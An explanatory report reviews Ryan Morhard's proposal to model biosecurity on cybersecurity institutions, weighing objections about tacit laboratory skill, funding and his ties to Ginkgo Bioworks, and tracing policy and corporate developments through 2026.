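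One parallel with cybersecurity is the detection of malicious code. In October 2022 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American spy agencies, announced tools for telling whether someone has engineered an organism. Such software looks for stretches of DNA that don't belong in the natural genome. A company could use it to prove that a rival stole its microbe, and a government could use it to spot a modified virus. But engineered organisms will be common in the economy Morhard predicts, so analysts will learn little about anyone's intentions from finding one, and will need to know what the added DNA does.

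He also wanted monitoring networks for microbes like those for computer viruses. Airport sampling is an early example. Such networks would help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks, which makes them the easiest of the three to justify.

The last idea borrowed from cybersecurity is security supplied by platforms. A business that rents computing from Amazon or Google gets much of its protection with the service. If companies likewise send their biological work to a few large providers, those providers can check designs and customers for all of them. This would help most against careless or inexperienced users. A capable attacker would avoid platforms that run these checks, so other suppliers would need similar rules.

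### Objections

People cannot be patched like software. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, and an owner can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup. A vaccine must be designed, tested, manufactured and delivered, and people may still refuse it. This difference especially weakens the passage in which Morhard imagines Covid-19 as a computer virus and says that industry would have met it with overwhelming force. Much of that response would have depended on repairing machines remotely.

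The best reply is that his proposal only requires the institutions to be similar. Detection, routine checks and a standing security budget make sense in both fields, and many computers go unpatched for months. This is enough to defend the proposal, but cybersecurity is still a worrying model because it tolerates frequent failures. Companies recover from most data breaches, but a society might not recover so easily from an engineered epidemic, so biosecurity would have to prevent more failures and rely less on recovering from them.

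Funding is another problem with the comparison. A company buys cybersecurity largely because a breach would hurt the company. Biotechnology firms have the same reason to stop thieves from stealing their strains, but most of the harm from an epidemic falls on other people. Growth in the industry could therefore protect trade secrets very well without protecting the public enough. Morhard expects "very committed stakeholders" but doesn't explain why they would pay for protection that mainly benefits the public.

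Ouagrham-Gormley challenges the idea of programmable biology more directly. Software runs the same way on any suitable machine, but laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute sent samples and detailed protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make the weapon from them. The designers had to come and work beside them, and the plant then needed three more years to adapt the process to its own equipment and conditions, bringing the total to five years. Some of the necessary skill belonged to teams and was lost when they broke up. Turning an organism into a weapon also requires producing it in quantity, stabilising it and finding a way to spread it.

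If she is right, cheap DNA adds less to the danger of an attack than one would expect from its price. The best reply comes from Morhard's account of platforms. A customer doesn't need the skill if a company's skilled staff will do the work, which makes it more important to check who the customer is. The Soviet cases also predate mail-order DNA and contract laboratories. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who think that obstacles such as access to laboratories are "falling apart". Her evidence about skill is still a good reason not to treat a DNA sequence as a finished weapon. It is much less relevant to monitoring, because natural epidemics don't depend on anyone's skill.

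Morhard's employer, Ginkgo Bioworks, also stood to gain from his advice. Its *Ginkgo Biosecurity Services* offered governments a pathogen monitoring network, and the company said it was helping to develop software that detects threats. Its main business was a platform of the kind that he wanted to provide security. Both the essay and the Lawfare article give his job title, but neither mentions that Ginkgo sold biosecurity services.

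In his defence, the comparison with cybersecurity appeared in Forum publications before he joined Ginkgo, and a better-funded BWC would have earned the company nothing. People who build a technology also often know best what it can do. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, not to dismiss them. His unsupported forecasts about market size and vaccine speed deserve the most scepticism.

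### Artificial intelligence

Morhard has published very little about AI. The essay mentions it once, along with computing and automation, as a technology that is speeding up biology. The Lawfare article mentions it only in the name of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he presented as a model for the biotechnology commission.

The Think Global Health article goes slightly further, describing AI as a way to analyse virus sequences, give early warning of dangerous variants and guide the design of updated vaccines, and listing it among the tools of modern biological production. None of the three pieces discusses whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, the question Ouagrham-Gormley took up in 2026. Ginkgo has since advertised its own AI, but no record shows that Morhard wrote or endorsed the company's statements about it.

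### After the essay

Morhard's proposals have had mixed success since 2022. The biotechnology order, which he had put first among his requests to Washington, lasted two and a half years before President Trump revoked it on 14 March 2025 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *President Trump Revokes 2022 EO on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing*). The White House objected that the order had funded "radical biotech and biomanufacturing initiatives".

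The pandemic treaty got further, and WHO's members adopted it in May 2025. Morhard had urged its negotiators to plan for the new industrial capacity or risk an agreement that was out of date from the start. The members left the terms for sharing pathogen samples, and the vaccines that companies develop from them, to a separate annex. The dispute over those terms supports his view that access would become a political question. The United States left WHO in January 2026 with $278 million in contributions unpaid, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University.

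In December 2022 the members of the BWC set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and verification was one of its subjects. Nearly two years later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) still called international biosecurity arrangements "outdated, underpowered, and under-resourced", which is close to Morhard's complaint. IBBIS, the body he had welcomed, was operating by then, and the World Economic Forum (2025) listed it as a partner in bringing together scientists, companies and civil society to work on a safe bioeconomy.

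American policy on synthetic DNA also remained unfinished. Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, on the safety of biological research, directed officials to revise the government's screening framework. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed parts of the order but warned that it threatened research needed to fight pandemics. In July 2026 the Pandora Report covered a Federation of American Scientists paper in which Sam Weiss Evans described American biosecurity governance as fragmented and proposed a more centralized system.

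Ginkgo's business is the most direct test of the prediction that platforms would supply biosecurity. In 2021 Kelly said that biosecurity "has to be at the foundation of Ginkgo's platform". The biosecurity unit's revenue fell from $53 million in 2024 to $37 million in 2025, and in February Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced that it would sell the "non-core" business for a minority stake in the new owner. The sale closed on 3 April, according to the company's *Ginkgo provides an update on its first quarter financial results* (2026).

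The buyer was the investment firm Kanders & Company, whose lawyers, Crowell & Moring (2026), reported that the business had raised $60 million in new capital. The business now operates as Perimeter Systems (2026) and sells biological threat detection. One of the leading platforms had thus decided that biosecurity was not part of its main business, the opposite of what Morhard had forecast, although investors evidently still see a market and plenty of cybersecurity companies are also independent.

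Morhard had by then moved to Takeda, a Japanese drug maker. The Atlantic Council lists his fields as technology and innovation and his region as East Asia. No article, speech or testimony from his time at Takeda in 2025 or 2026 has been found, so it is not known whether he still holds the views he published in 2022.
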